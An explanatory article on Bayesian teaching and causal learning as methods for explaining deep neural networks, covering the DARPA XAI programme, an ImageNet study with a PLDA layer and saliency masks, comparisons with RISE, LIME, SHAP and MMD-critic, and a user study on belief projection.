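# Bayesian teaching and causal learning as ways to explain deep neural networks

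## The two proposals and where they came from

Bayesian teaching and causal learning are two methods for explaining the decisions of deep neural networks, the kind of machine-learning model behind most current image recognition and language software. In Bayesian teaching, a program picks a few examples from which a person can work out how the network decides. Causal learning builds a much smaller model of the network, in terms such as "head" or "outline", and uses it to find out what would change the network's output. Researchers in the United States developed both as ways of explaining networks in 2017 and 2018, with funding from the same military research programme.

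### Why a network is hard to read

A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, a few for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −0.5, such a unit gives 0.5. This result is called the unit's activation, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The last layer turns its inputs into a probability for each label. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many labelled examples to make the right label more probable.

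So the decision rule is no secret. Anyone who has the weights can recompute every step. The trouble is that the rule consists of millions of numbers and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, give a neat argument for why staring at single activations may not help. Insert two extra layers into a network, both purely linear, with weight matrices that are inverses of each other. The later layer undoes the earlier one, so every output stays as it was, yet the activations between them can now be almost any mixture of the old ones. Whatever a unit at that point seemed to stand for, there is a network with identical behaviour in which no unit stands for it. (This doesn't prove that single units never mean anything, only that nothing obliges them to.)

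Both methods keep the trained network, called the target model, as it is, whereas some other approaches replace it with a more readable model. They then produce a separate explanation for a person, called the explainee. Because the explanation is separate from the network, it can describe the network incorrectly.

### Bayes' rule and causal graphs

Both methods rest on older theory, which a simple example can introduce. Suppose a network sorts street photographs into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" but, unknown to its users, responds only to legs.

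A user has two guesses about the network, "it goes by heads" and "it goes by legs", and gives each a probability of 0.5. These are the prior probabilities. Now the user sees a photograph of somebody whose head is out of the frame, and the network outputs "pedestrian". If it went by legs, that output would have had a probability of 0.9, say, allowing for errors; if it went by heads, 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of what happened (the likelihood) and rescales so that the results add up to one:

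P(legs | output) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The result is the posterior probability. A photograph of a whole person would not have helped this user choose between the two guesses, because "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.9 under both and the posterior would stay at 0.5. Bayesian teaching is a way to find photographs that would help.

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. In the toy case there is an arrow from "person in the scene" to "head visible", another from "person in the scene" to "legs visible", and one from "legs visible" to the network's output. Harradon and colleagues take their formalism from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, conditional on its direct causes. Here that is

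P(person) × P(head | person) × P(legs | person) × P(output | legs)

The graph matters because observing a variable differs from setting it. Suppose half the photographs contain a person, every person shows both head and legs, and the network makes no errors. Someone who only observes finds a perfect correlation between heads and the label "pedestrian". Someone who intervenes paints out the head in every photograph, which Pearl writes as do(head = absent). This removes the factor P(head | person) from the formula and leaves the rest unchanged. The legs are still there, so the network still labels half the photographs "pedestrian". It also labels half of them "pedestrian" when a head is pasted into every photograph, so heads have no effect on this network.

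In medicine or economics, such interventions are expensive or forbidden. They are easy with a neural network, because a researcher can edit the image or overwrite an activation and run the network again. This is a large part of the appeal of causal methods for explaining neural networks.

### Explanation as teaching

Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, propose explaining models through data, because every machine-learning model learns from data and people can usually interpret data even if they know nothing about weights and layers. Explanation, in their proposal, reverses modelling by going from the model back to data. It consists of a small subset of the data that would lead a learner to conclusions similar to those the entire data set would lead to.

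Choosing the subset requires predicting how the learner will respond, so the method includes a computable model of a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The method weights each subset in proportion to the probability that this simulated learner reaches the intended conclusion. Related work on machine teaching, the general problem of choosing data so that a given learner reaches a given conclusion, typically searches for the single best set.

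The idea came out of the psychology of teaching. In an early experiment by Shafto and Noah Goodman, people taught each other the position of a hidden rectangle on a game board by showing points labelled as inside or outside it. A model in which teacher and learner each assume that the other is cooperating described both the points teachers chose and the guesses learners made. Shafto and other co-authors later used the method to select speech sounds for teaching the vowel categories of a language, and the selected sounds resembled the odd speech that adults use with infants. They also had a program sort images into visual categories and select a few images to convey each one. Online workers who saw the selected images inferred the program's categories more accurately than workers who saw the images with the highest likelihood under the model.

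That program was a statistical clustering model, not a deep network. For deep networks, Yang and Shafto offered only an argument in 2017. They wrote that Bayesian teaching applies to any model that can be cast as Bayesian inference, and that recent mathematical work had interpreted deep networks this way. They listed two open challenges, among others: extending the method to more expressive models, and handling the computation, since the number of possible subsets grows very quickly with subset size. They also granted that examples alone don't cover everything philosophers and psychologists mean by explanation.

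Since 2025 the name "Bayesian teaching" has had a second meaning. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses it for training a language model to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly to recommend flights to simulated users. The learner is the language model, and the purpose is to improve its reasoning, not to explain anything to a person.

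### Explanation as a causal model

Harradon and colleagues make a stronger claim than Yang and Shafto do. They write that explanations "*must be*" causal models, because asking why a network made a decision means asking which changes to the input would change the output and which would leave it the same. They cite the philosopher James Woodward for this view. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the milder hypothesis that a causal model people can understand is an effective and "often necessary" tool.

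The milder version is easier to defend, because a set of well-chosen photographs may let a person predict what the network will do even though it is not a causal model. A defender of the strong version could answer that the photographs help only insofar as the person infers a causal rule from them. That seems plausible, but it would mean that the explainer need not provide the causal model itself.

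Harradon and colleagues also require an explanation to use concepts that people understand. A network is already a causal model of itself, with every neuron as a variable, and anyone with full access can set a neuron to zero and observe the exact effects. They accept that this model is technically correct but reject it as an explanation, because it means little to a person that some numbered neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian. Nor can a person use the model to find out whether the pedestrian's head mattered, because it allows interventions only on neurons.

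Their model therefore places concept variables between the network's inputs and outputs. Each concept variable summarizes many activations and is meant to stand for something a person can name. They obtain these variables by training an auxiliary network to compress the activations. Ideally, they say, the model with concepts should give the same joint probabilities for inputs and outputs as the model with neurons, and the same effects of intervening on the input. In their example, one could use such a model to estimate the probability that a self-driving car would have turned right had there been no pedestrian in the image.

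They contrast this with saliency maps, image overlays that show how much each pixel contributed to a classification. Many of these maps rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the pixels. Removing a head is a large change, so the gradient may not predict its effect.

The proposal's two ideal conditions both concern agreement with the network, but they don't ensure that a person looking at a concept variable will recognise anything in it or name it correctly.

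### The DARPA programme

Both papers acknowledge funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for speculative research on behalf of the US military. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), came out on 10 August and presented the opacity of AI systems as a by-product of their success. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could largely read, and explanations were built from a trace of their inference steps, but these systems were expensive to build and brittle. The learned systems that replaced them worked far better but were far more opaque.

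DARPA wanted explanations for people who use such systems, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether a lead flagged by software deserves more work. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes this user as an expert in the domain but not in machine learning. This requirement suits both proposals because it rules out explanations in terms of neurons and favours material that the user already knows how to judge.

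The call sketched three strategies, as illustrations and not as a complete list:

- Deep explanation changes deep learning itself, so that networks learn more explainable features or generate explanations along with their outputs.
- Interpretable models are alternatives to deep networks that learn a more structured or causal model from the start.
- Model induction leaves the trained model alone, treats it as a black box, experiments with it and infers an approximate model that people can understand.

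*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that research began in May 2017 with eleven developer teams. Another team worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The programme ended in 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021).

David Gunning, who managed the programme, listed the teams in a table in his slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*. The table gives each team's explainable model and its explanation interface, the part the user sees. The Rutgers University team of Yang and Shafto has "Model Induction" as its model and "Bayesian Teaching" as its interface. Charles River Analytics, the company where Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg worked, has "Causal Modeling" as its model and "Narrative Generation" as its interface.

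Charles River Analytics called its project CAMEL, for Causal Models to Explain Learning. The company put the contract at close to $8 million over four years, with Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and Roth Cognitive Engineering as partners. That is about $2 million a year, the top of the funding range that Gunning (2016) gave prospective applicants in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

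CAMEL doesn't fit neatly under any of the three strategies. The call mentions causal models under interpretable models, as replacements for a network. CAMEL instead experiments on a network that someone else has trained, which is model induction, and Gunning and Aha label it "Causal Model Induction". But it also looks at the activations inside the network, so Gunning uses the term "grey box" in his slides.

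### Predicting a network and describing it

An explanation of a network can be judged separately on its fidelity and its faithfulness. Fidelity is how often a person who has received the explanation correctly predicts the network's decision. Faithfulness is how well the explanation agrees with what the network computes.

The pedestrian detector shows how the two can differ. If every person in a collection shows both head and legs, a user who is told that the detector goes by heads will predict every output correctly. Fidelity is then perfect, even though the explanation is false. The complete list of weights would be as faithful as an explanation can be, but no one can work out from it what the network will output for a photograph in which a parked car hides a man's legs, even though the weights determine the answer. A user given the weights will probably predict "pedestrian", since a man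 is plainly there, while the network outputs "no pedestrian".

That wrong answer is an example of belief projection, in which people assume that an AI will decide as they would. Belief projection also undermines the perfect score above, because a user with no explanation would have predicted just as well on photographs of whole people. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless it is compared with how well people predict in a condition without explanations. DARPA's evaluation plan included such a condition.

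The plan offered less on faithfulness. Gunning and Aha list measures of user satisfaction, task performance, appropriate trust and users' ability to predict the system in new situations, along with a check of explanations against general criteria of goodness. None of these directly compares an explanation with the network's computation. The call even suggested that model induction might use storytelling techniques to "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning. Such an account could score well with users and still be false, like the one about heads.

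Selecting better examples from the same collection cannot correct that falsehood either. Each photograph in the collection is equally probable under "heads" and under "legs", so by Bayes' rule the user's probability for each rule stays at 0.5 however many photographs a program selects. To tell the two rules apart, the user needs a photograph that the collection does not contain, which someone has to make by taking a new one or painting the head out of an existing one.

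## Selecting the examples that explain a network's decision

Bayesian teaching chooses an explanation by asking what a person would probably conclude from it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the rule as

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Θ (theta) stands for what the person should understand, and x for one candidate explanation. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that the explainee model, the program's stand-in for the person, arrives at Θ after receiving x. P(x) is a weight the designer gives x in advance. The sum runs over every candidate x′ in a fixed pool, so that the probabilities of showing each candidate add up to one. P_T(x | Θ), with T for teacher, is the probability of showing x.

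For the pedestrian detector that relies on legs, suppose the pool contains only the two earlier photographs. The one of the whole person left the user's probability for "legs" at 0.5, and the one with the head out of the frame raised it to 0.9. With equal weights P(x), the program shows the whole person with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 and the headless one with probability 0.64. If headless photographs are hard to find, the designer might give them half the weight of ordinary ones, which changes the probabilities to 0.53 for the whole person and 0.47 for the headless one. Yang, Folke and Shafto mention that P(x) can reflect cost or a preference for simple explanations.

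Examples don't score higher in the formula for being typical. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching "even numbers" with three examples. Someone who draws even numbers at random from a finite list, with replacement, is exactly as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

### Four choices

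Nobody can compute anything with the formula until they have settled four things.

Anyone who uses Bayesian teaching to explain a network has to specify Θ, what the person should understand. For a deep network, Yang and Shafto proposed in 2017 that Θ should be the weights, which is about as much as anyone could ask an explanation to convey. Later work uses narrower targets, such as the network's label for a single photograph or the boundary between two labels near that photograph. The choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. A doctor may want to know why a classifier found cancer in one scan, whereas a chief radiologist deciding which scans to leave to the classifier needs to know where it goes wrong in general.

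They also have to say what the program may show, which could be training photographs, regions of a photograph, single pixels, or a small model such as a decision tree. This determines the pool of candidates, which a designer can keep small for the user's sake, for instance by allowing only a few images per explanation or by confining a saliency map of a chest X-ray to the lungs.

The next component is the explainee model, P_L(Θ | x). Yang, Folke and Shafto hold that every explanation method contains one, even if its inventors didn't state it. If the model is wrong, the program will select explanations that suit someone other than the person receiving them.

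Finally, once every candidate has a score, the program can either always show the one with the highest score or draw one at random according to P_T.

### An implementation on ImageNet

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) applies Bayesian teaching to ResNet-50, a standard image network, using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Θ is the network's label for one photograph, the target image. The explanation is a set of four training photographs, two from the category the network chose and two from one alternative. In the paper's running example, the target image shows a barn, but the network labels it "flagpole". The user sees two flagpoles and two barns and has to guess which label the network gave. The goal is for the user to guess the network's wrong label, "flagpole".

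To score a set of four examples, the program needs the probability that someone who has seen only those four would say "flagpole". ResNet-50 can't provide this because its last layer holds fixed weights for 1,000 categories, learned from the whole collection, and has no way to account for someone having seen only those four. The authors say that the method needs a model capable of probabilistic inference on the two-way choice, and that ResNet-50 is deterministic.

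So they replaced the last layer with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical model of how examples cluster into categories. The rest of ResNet-50 turns each photograph into a list of numbers, its feature vector. PLDA shifts, rotates and rescales this vector to produce a new one, u. It assumes that each category has a centre, that the centres scatter around zero with variance Ψ (psi), and that each category's photographs scatter around its centre with variance 1. Under these assumptions, two examples are enough to estimate a category's centre, and a formula gives the probability of any further photograph.

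Three equations carry the method. Write d* for the target image, y* for the network's label, τ* for the pair of examples from that category and τ for the pair from the alternative. The authors give every set of four the same prior weight, so P(x) cancels and the teaching probability becomes

P_T(τ*, τ | y*, d*) = f_L(y* | τ*, τ, d*) / Σ f_L(y* | τ*′, τ′, d*)

The quantity f_L is the simulated explainee fidelity, the probability that the four examples lead the explainee model to the network's label. It compares how well the target image fits each pair:

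f_L(y* | τ*, τ, d*) = f(d* | τ*) / (f(d* | τ*) + f(d* | τ))

And the fit to a pair of examples with transformed features u₁ and u₂ is the height, at the target's own position u*, of a normal curve with

mean = Ψ / (2Ψ + 1) × (u₁ + u₂) and variance = Ψ / (2Ψ + 1) + 1

The variance has two parts because the explainee model includes uncertainty about both where the centre is and how far the target falls from it. This closed form comes from earlier work by some of the same people, *Bayesian teaching of image categories* (Vong, Sojitra and colleagues, 2018), which used PLDA to pick three photographs for each category. In that paper, Θ was the set of category centres that the model had learned, rather than its label for one photograph.

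In the ImageNet study, the pool for one target image holds around 10¹¹ sets of four photographs, and the program scored a million of them. A set counted as "helpful" if its simulated explainee fidelity exceeded 0.8. For comparison, the researchers chose "random" sets spread evenly over five bands of fidelity from 0 to 1, rather than drawing photographs at random, which means many of these sets should mislead.

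The PLDA layer makes the network less accurate. With it, the network's top prediction was right for 52.86% of photographs across the 1,000 categories, and the right label was among its top five predictions for 76.29%. For the experiment, the researchers retrained the layer on only 100 categories, and participants had to guess the labels this model assigned. The examples therefore explain a hybrid, which uses ResNet-50's features but assigns labels from them in a different way. When the hybrid and ResNet-50 disagree about a photograph, the four examples explain a decision that ResNet-50 did not make. An engineer who wanted to explain a network already in use would have to replace it with the hybrid or show that the two seldom disagree.

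The target model and the explainee model also share their features and their PLDA parameters, but the target model chooses among 100 categories after training on roughly 100,000 photographs, while the explainee model chooses between two after seeing four. Yang, Vong and colleagues describe the task as using the small set to explain an inference from the large one. They justify using the explainee model in place of a person on the ground that ResNet-50 learned from labels that people gave and predicts such labels well. This still assumes that the person extracts the same features from a photograph as the network does, though an explanation was supposed to bring about much of that agreement. The equation for f_L also gives the two labels equal starting probabilities, which a person who can see that the photograph shows a barn wouldn't do.

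### A worked example in one dimension

A single number is enough to show how the scoring works, although real feature vectors are long. Let u measure how tall and thin the main object looks, and let Ψ = 1. The mean is then (u₁ + u₂) / 3 and the variance is 4/3. The target image has u* = 1 and shows a barn with a conspicuous weathervane. The network has labelled the image "flagpole". Suppose the pool contains only three sets of examples.

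| Set | Flagpole examples | Barn examples | Means (flagpole, barn) | Simulated explainee fidelity | Teaching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | −2, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| B | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| C | −2, −1 | 2, 1 | −1, 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

In set A, the flagpole curve peaks at the target, where its height is 0.346. The barn curve peaks two units away, and its height at the target is 0.077. The fidelity is therefore 0.346 / (0.346 + 0.077) = 0.82. In set B, the target is one unit from each mean, so the explainee model gives each label a probability of 0.5. Set C reverses set A, with squat flagpoles and tall barns, so the explainee model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.18. The three fidelities add up to 1.5, and dividing each by 1.5 gives the teaching probabilities.

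In set B, the flagpole examples both sit at 3 and the barns at 0, so the target at 1 is closer to the barns. The explainee model still gives the two categories equal probability, because its prior places category centres near zero, which pulls its estimate of the flagpole mean from 3 to 2. With Ψ = 100, a prior that allows centres almost anywhere, the pull is negligible and the fidelity of the same four photographs drops from 0.50 to 0.27. An explanation's score therefore depends on what the designer thinks the explainee believed beforehand, even when the network and the photographs stay the same.

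Sets of examples can also score high for different reasons. A set D with flagpoles at 3 and 3 and barns at −3 and −3 has a fidelity of 0.95, higher than A's, even though A's flagpoles centre exactly on the target and D's do not. D scores higher because its barns are so squat that the target could hardly be one of them. This is sound if the only aim is for the user to guess the label of this one photograph. But a user who took the four examples as a fair picture of how the network represents barns would learn something false and apply it to the next photograph.

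With only A, B and C in the pool, how the program picks a set matters a good deal. A program that always shows the best set shows A, with a fidelity of 0.82. One that samples by teaching probability shows the misleading set C about one time in eight, and its average fidelity is 0.63, against 0.50 for picking a set blindly. Yang, Folke and Shafto argue for sampling because the explainee model is never quite right. A program that always shows the top-scoring set will therefore make the same mistake every time, whereas sampling spreads the risk. Sampling also shows people some supposedly poor explanations, which is the only way to find out whether they are poor.

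This argument weakens when the pool is large. Fidelity can't exceed 1, so under the formula an excellent set is at most about twice as likely to be picked as a set with a fidelity of 0.50. If one set in a hundred scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.50, sampling by teaching probability picks the excellent set only 1.9% of the time, compared with 1% for a blind draw. The version of the formula in *Showing versus Doing* can favor the best sets more strongly, because it raises the learner's probability to a power α before rescaling. With equal prior weights, α = 1 gives proportional sampling, and as α grows the rule approaches always picking the best set. At α = 5, set A's probability in the three-set example rises from 0.55 to 0.92.

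The ImageNet study did neither. The researchers wanted sets of known quality across the whole range, so they selected directly by fidelity and didn't need the denominator. They used the explainee model and its score from Bayesian teaching, but they didn't choose the photographs using P_T, the distribution that sets Bayesian teaching apart from other machine teaching.

### From photographs to pixels

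Nothing in the formula requires that an example be a whole photograph. Yang, Vong and colleagues also treat the pixels of a photograph as examples and ask which of them would lead a learner to the label. The explanation x is now a mask, a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the photograph by the mask leaves a pixel alone where the number is 1 and blacks it out where it is 0. The teaching probability of a mask m, for a photograph d and label y, is

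Q_T(m | y, d) ∝ g_L(y | d, m) p(m)

where g_L is the probability that the network gives label y when it receives the masked photograph.

Here the best mask would be a poor explanation. In a photograph of seven goldfish, a mask that uncovers any one fish may already get a high probability for "goldfish", and the winning mask might hide the other six. The researchers therefore compute the average mask, with each mask counting in proportion to its teaching probability. Since the masks m₁, m₂, … already come from the prior p(m), this average is

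map = Σ mᵢ gᵢ / Σ gᵢ

To make a saliency map, the program first resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. It then generates 1,000 smooth random surfaces of the same size and maps their heights to the range from 0 to 1, producing masks with soft-edged openings. It multiplies the photograph by each mask and runs the network on each result. Finally, it averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network gave to the label. In the resulting map, pixels are bright if they tended to be visible when the network gave the label a high probability.

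In a example small enough to work out by hand, a photograph of a pedestrian has two regions, head and legs, and the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8 when the legs are visible and 0 otherwise. The four possible masks show neither region, only the head, only the legs, or both. Their weights are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to 1.6. The legs are visible in both masks with nonzero weight, so their value is 1.6 / 1.6 = 1. The head is visible in one of these two, so its value is 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. The head is also visible in half of all masks, so a value of 0.5 means that uncovering it makes no difference. A user looking at the colours on the map could easily think it means the head is half as important as the legs.

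Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, had arrived at the same map without any teacher or learner. RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. They define the importance of a pixel as the network's average output over all masks that leave the pixel visible, and estimate it as

importance = Σ mᵢ gᵢ / (N × E[M])

where N is the number of masks and E[M] is the average value of a mask at that pixel. The sum on top is the one that the teaching calculation uses. Only the divisor differs: the teaching version divides by the sum of the network's outputs, which is one number for the whole image. If every pixel is equally likely to be visible, N × E[M] is also one number for the whole image, and the two maps agree up to a constant factor. In the example above N × E[M] is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so RISE gives the legs 0.8 and the head 0.4, and both are 0.8 times the teaching values. With masks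 that uncover some parts of the image more often than others, the maps would come apart.

The implementations differ in how they make masks. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a 7 by 7 grid, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph with blurred edges, and shift it by a random amount. They used 8,000 masks for ResNet-50 but still report that some maps were noisy. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so with 1,000 masks it should be nearly three times as large, other things being equal.

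In the pixel version of Bayesian teaching, the learner term g_L is the output of the network itself. The calculation models a person only by assuming that they will respond to the masked photograph as ResNet-50 does. Petsiuk and colleagues made no claims about people. They wanted to keep people out of the evaluation, and argued that a human judge rewards a map for marking what a human would have looked at. In their main test, they blacked out pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the network's confidence fell, using the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area is better, and on ResNet-50 it was 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a method that reads gradients inside the network. RISE and the pixel version of Bayesian teaching produce the same map but justify it differently. In RISE, the map describes how the network responds to missing pixels, and there is some evidence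 that the description is faithful. In Bayesian teaching, the map is meant to teach a person, so its success depends on whether people read such maps in the way the model assumes. Yang, Folke and Shafto later proposed in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) that people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves, which is a different model of the person receiving the explanation.

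In the ImageNet study, participants who saw examples and maps side by side were looking at explanations of two models that differ only in the last layer. The examples explained the hybrid, which has the PLDA layer. The researchers computed the maps with the original ResNet-50, because it already produces a probability for each of its 1,000 labels. However, they took the target image's label from the hybrid. If the hybrid labels a photograph "flagpole" and ResNet-50 labels it "barn", the map marks the pixels that support "flagpole", even though ResNet-50 did not choose that label.

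### LIME, SHAP and MMD-critic as teaching

If RISE is a case of Bayesian teaching, other methods may be too. Yang, Folke and Shafto find the same components in several of them.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by approximating the network near that input with a simple model. LIME makes many variants of the input, for instance by hiding some regions of a photograph, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a linear model with few terms to these outputs and presents the regions with large weights as important.

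*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature a weight but requires the weights to meet three conditions. They must add up exactly to the difference between the network's output and a baseline. A missing feature must get no weight. A feature's weight must not fall if the network changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features. A theorem from game theory shows that only one way of assigning weights meets all three conditions.

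*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents MMD-critic, a method that selects photographs from a collection as prototypes and criticisms. The prototypes together resemble the whole collection as closely as possible by a statistical measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The criticisms show what the prototypes fail to capture.

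In the terms of the teaching equation, the methods look like this:

| Method | To be understood (Θ) | Shown (x) | What supplies P_L(Θ given x) | How the program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the ImageNet study | Label of one photograph | Four training photographs | PLDA classifier that knows only these four | Fidelity above 0.8 |
| RISE | Label of one photograph | A mask | The network's own output on the masked photograph | Average over masks |
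| LIME | Decision boundary near one input | Weights of a linear model | Match between the linear boundary and the network's | Best match |
| SHAP | Output for one input | A weight for each feature | Additive model that must match exactly | The only solution |
| MMD-critic | Distribution of images in a category | A set of photographs | Similarity between the set and the distribution | Best match, or worst for criticisms |

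The table shows that most of these methods have little to do with a person. For LIME, the "explainee" is a formula that measures how well a line fits. A real user sees a few highlighted regions instead of the line. Yang, Folke and Shafto concede in a footnote that turning weights into highlighted regions is, strictly speaking, another teaching problem, whose remaining components nobody has specified. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that the fitting procedure also introduces uncertainties, so even the fit is less settled than "best match" suggests.

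SHAP's entry also depends on an unstated choice. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the solution is unique only after someone chooses a value function, which defines the network's output when some features are absent. A network always needs a full image, so absent features might be blacked out, blurred, or filled in from another photograph, and each choice can give different weights. The teaching equation includes this choice in P_L, which makes it look like an assumption about the learner, although it is an assumption about how to query the network.

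MMD-critic fits worst. Its prototypes satisfy the equation by bringing the learner's picture of the category close to the true one, but its criticisms are chosen to make the two differ as much as possible. Yang, Folke and Shafto record this as a second "sub-target", but a rule for steering a learner towards Θ then also covers steering the learner away from it. Kim and colleagues have a good reason for showing criticisms, which is that people over-generalise from typical cases. Expressing that reason as teaching would require a learner who sees prototypes and criticisms together and ends up with a better idea of the category than prototypes alone would give, and the recasting doesn't include one.

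### Whether a scheme that fits every method predicts anything

Nearly every explanation method minimises some measure of error, or loss, and any method that does so can be recast as Bayesian teaching by definition. Suppose the learner reaches Θ with probability e^(−loss). An explanation with a loss of 0.2 then has P_L = 0.82, and one with a loss of 1 has P_L = 0.37. With equal prior weights, the explanation with the smallest loss always has the highest teaching probability. This construction works for bad methods as well as good ones, so the fact that LIME and SHAP fit the equation is not evidence about people or networks. Yang, Folke and Shafto come close to making this point when they write that much of the literature embodies the learner model as a loss function.

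Other schemes also cover these methods. Lundberg and Lee had already grouped six methods under additive attribution. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) bases a general framework on removing features. That framework also includes RISE, which scores each pixel by the mean prediction when that pixel is included.

The Bayesian teaching equation also provides no basis for choosing among its own instances. RISE and SHAP are both instances, but they can give different scores for the same network and photograph. For the pedestrian detector, RISE gives the legs 0.8 and the head 0.4. If hidden regions count as black, SHAP gives the legs 0.8 and the head 0, because uncovering the head never changes the output. A user who takes these scores at face value will think that the head matters somewhat under RISE and not at all under SHAP.

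Yang, Folke and Shafto have a reply, which is that the point of splitting methods into components is to test the components. They compare this to unit tests in software, where a programmer checks one function at a time before assembling the program. Because an explanation is supposed to change what a person believes, they argue, each such test has to be a study with users:

- To test a target inference, show people explanations of several kinds and see whether some targets are always harder to convey than others. If the ranking stays the same whatever the explanation, the target behaves as an independent part. If it changes, target and explanation have to count as one unit.
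- To test a medium, measure how easily people process it. People reason better about probabilities when they see them as frequencies, for instance, and that finding doesn't depend on any particular network.
- To test an explainee model, have it predict people's responses to many explanations, including ones that it expects to mislead, and compare.

In this account, the teacher needs no separate test because the other components determine it. Once those components have passed their tests, a developer could combine them freely. Five targets, five media and five explainee models would give 125 possible methods but only 15 components to test, so Yang, Folke and Shafto promise an exponential saving in development time.

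This only partly answers the charge that the framework is empty. Someone who fills in P_L with a definite model of a person makes a claim that could be false. The model of human teachers by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) was of this kind, because people might have chosen different examples from the ones it predicted. But a failed prediction would count against the model of the person, not the equation. The framework is better seen as a useful checklist. It makes a developer who uses LIME write down what the user is supposed to infer from a highlighted region, an assumption that the usual presentation leaves out.

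The promised saving is harder to defend because it requires that parts which work separately also work together, and the paper calls its tests only "semi-independent". Some parts can't be combined. If Θ is an internal quantity such as a PLDA category centre, the explainee model must also be a PLDA model, because no other kind has such a centre to learn. People may also read a saliency map differently when four photographs are next to it, and testing either medium alone would not reveal that. The paper also concedes that researchers rarely evaluate individual components, and it leaves the validity of its own suggested recombinations to future research.

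The ImageNet study is an exception, at least for its explainee model. This model assigns a number to every set of four photographs, and some of those numbers are low. If the model is accurate, people who see the equivalent of set C should guess the network's label less often than people who see the equivalent of set A.

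## Testing the selected examples on people

Yang and colleagues tested their explainee model on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They told the workers that a robot had learned to classify photographs but sometimes made mistakes. On each trial, a worker saw a target image with two possible labels and picked the one they thought the robot would choose. The researchers didn't tell workers whether their guesses were right. They excluded 25 of the 656 participants for answering in under a second per trial, leaving 631. Each worker did 150 trials in about 15 minutes for $2.50.

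The network had labelled 50 of the 150 target images correctly and 100 incorrectly. For the mislabelled images, the two options were the true label and the network's wrong label. For the correctly labelled images, they were the true label and a category that the network often confuses with it.

The researchers varied the category labels, the examples and the saliency maps. The labels were either real names, such as "Border terrier" and "Norwich terrier", or just "Category A" and "Category B". Workers saw no examples, helpful examples, or random sets that ranged from helpful to misleading. They also saw either no saliency maps or maps in one of two styles, a coloured overlay or a blur over the unimportant parts. Of the 18 possible conditions, the researchers ran 15. They left out the three with anonymous labels and no examples, because workers would have had no basis for choosing a category.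 The two map styles worked about equally well, and the researchers pooled them in the main analysis.

### Full explanation against none

The main comparison is between 66 workers who saw real names, helpful examples and maps, and 76 who saw only the target image and the names. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity over all trials | 49.8% (48.8–50.8) | 55.0% (52.6–57.5) |
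| Errors foreseen | 32.5% (31.0–34.1) | 44.0% (39.7–48.4) |
| Correct decisions foreseen | 85.3% (83.1–87.2) | 78.9% (71.6–84.8) |

Workers who saw explanations predicted more of the model's errors but fewer of its correct decisions. Because two thirds of the trials were errors, total fidelity rose by about five percentage points, a modest gain on a task where random guessing gives 50%. Both groups did worse than chance on the errors. The workers who saw explanations also differed more from one another than the control group did, so some probably benefited much more than others.

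### Belief projection

People can only do worse than chance if something biases them towards the wrong answer, and here it was the true label. A worker who sees a barn expects the network to answer "barn", but on two thirds of the trials the network had answered something else.

Yang and colleagues calculate that under pure belief projection, a person who recognises every photograph and assumes the network does too would predict all of its correct decisions and none of its errors, for a total fidelity of 33%. The control group predicted 85% of the correct decisions and 33% of the errors, which is closer to this pattern than to random guessing or a perfect understanding of the network.

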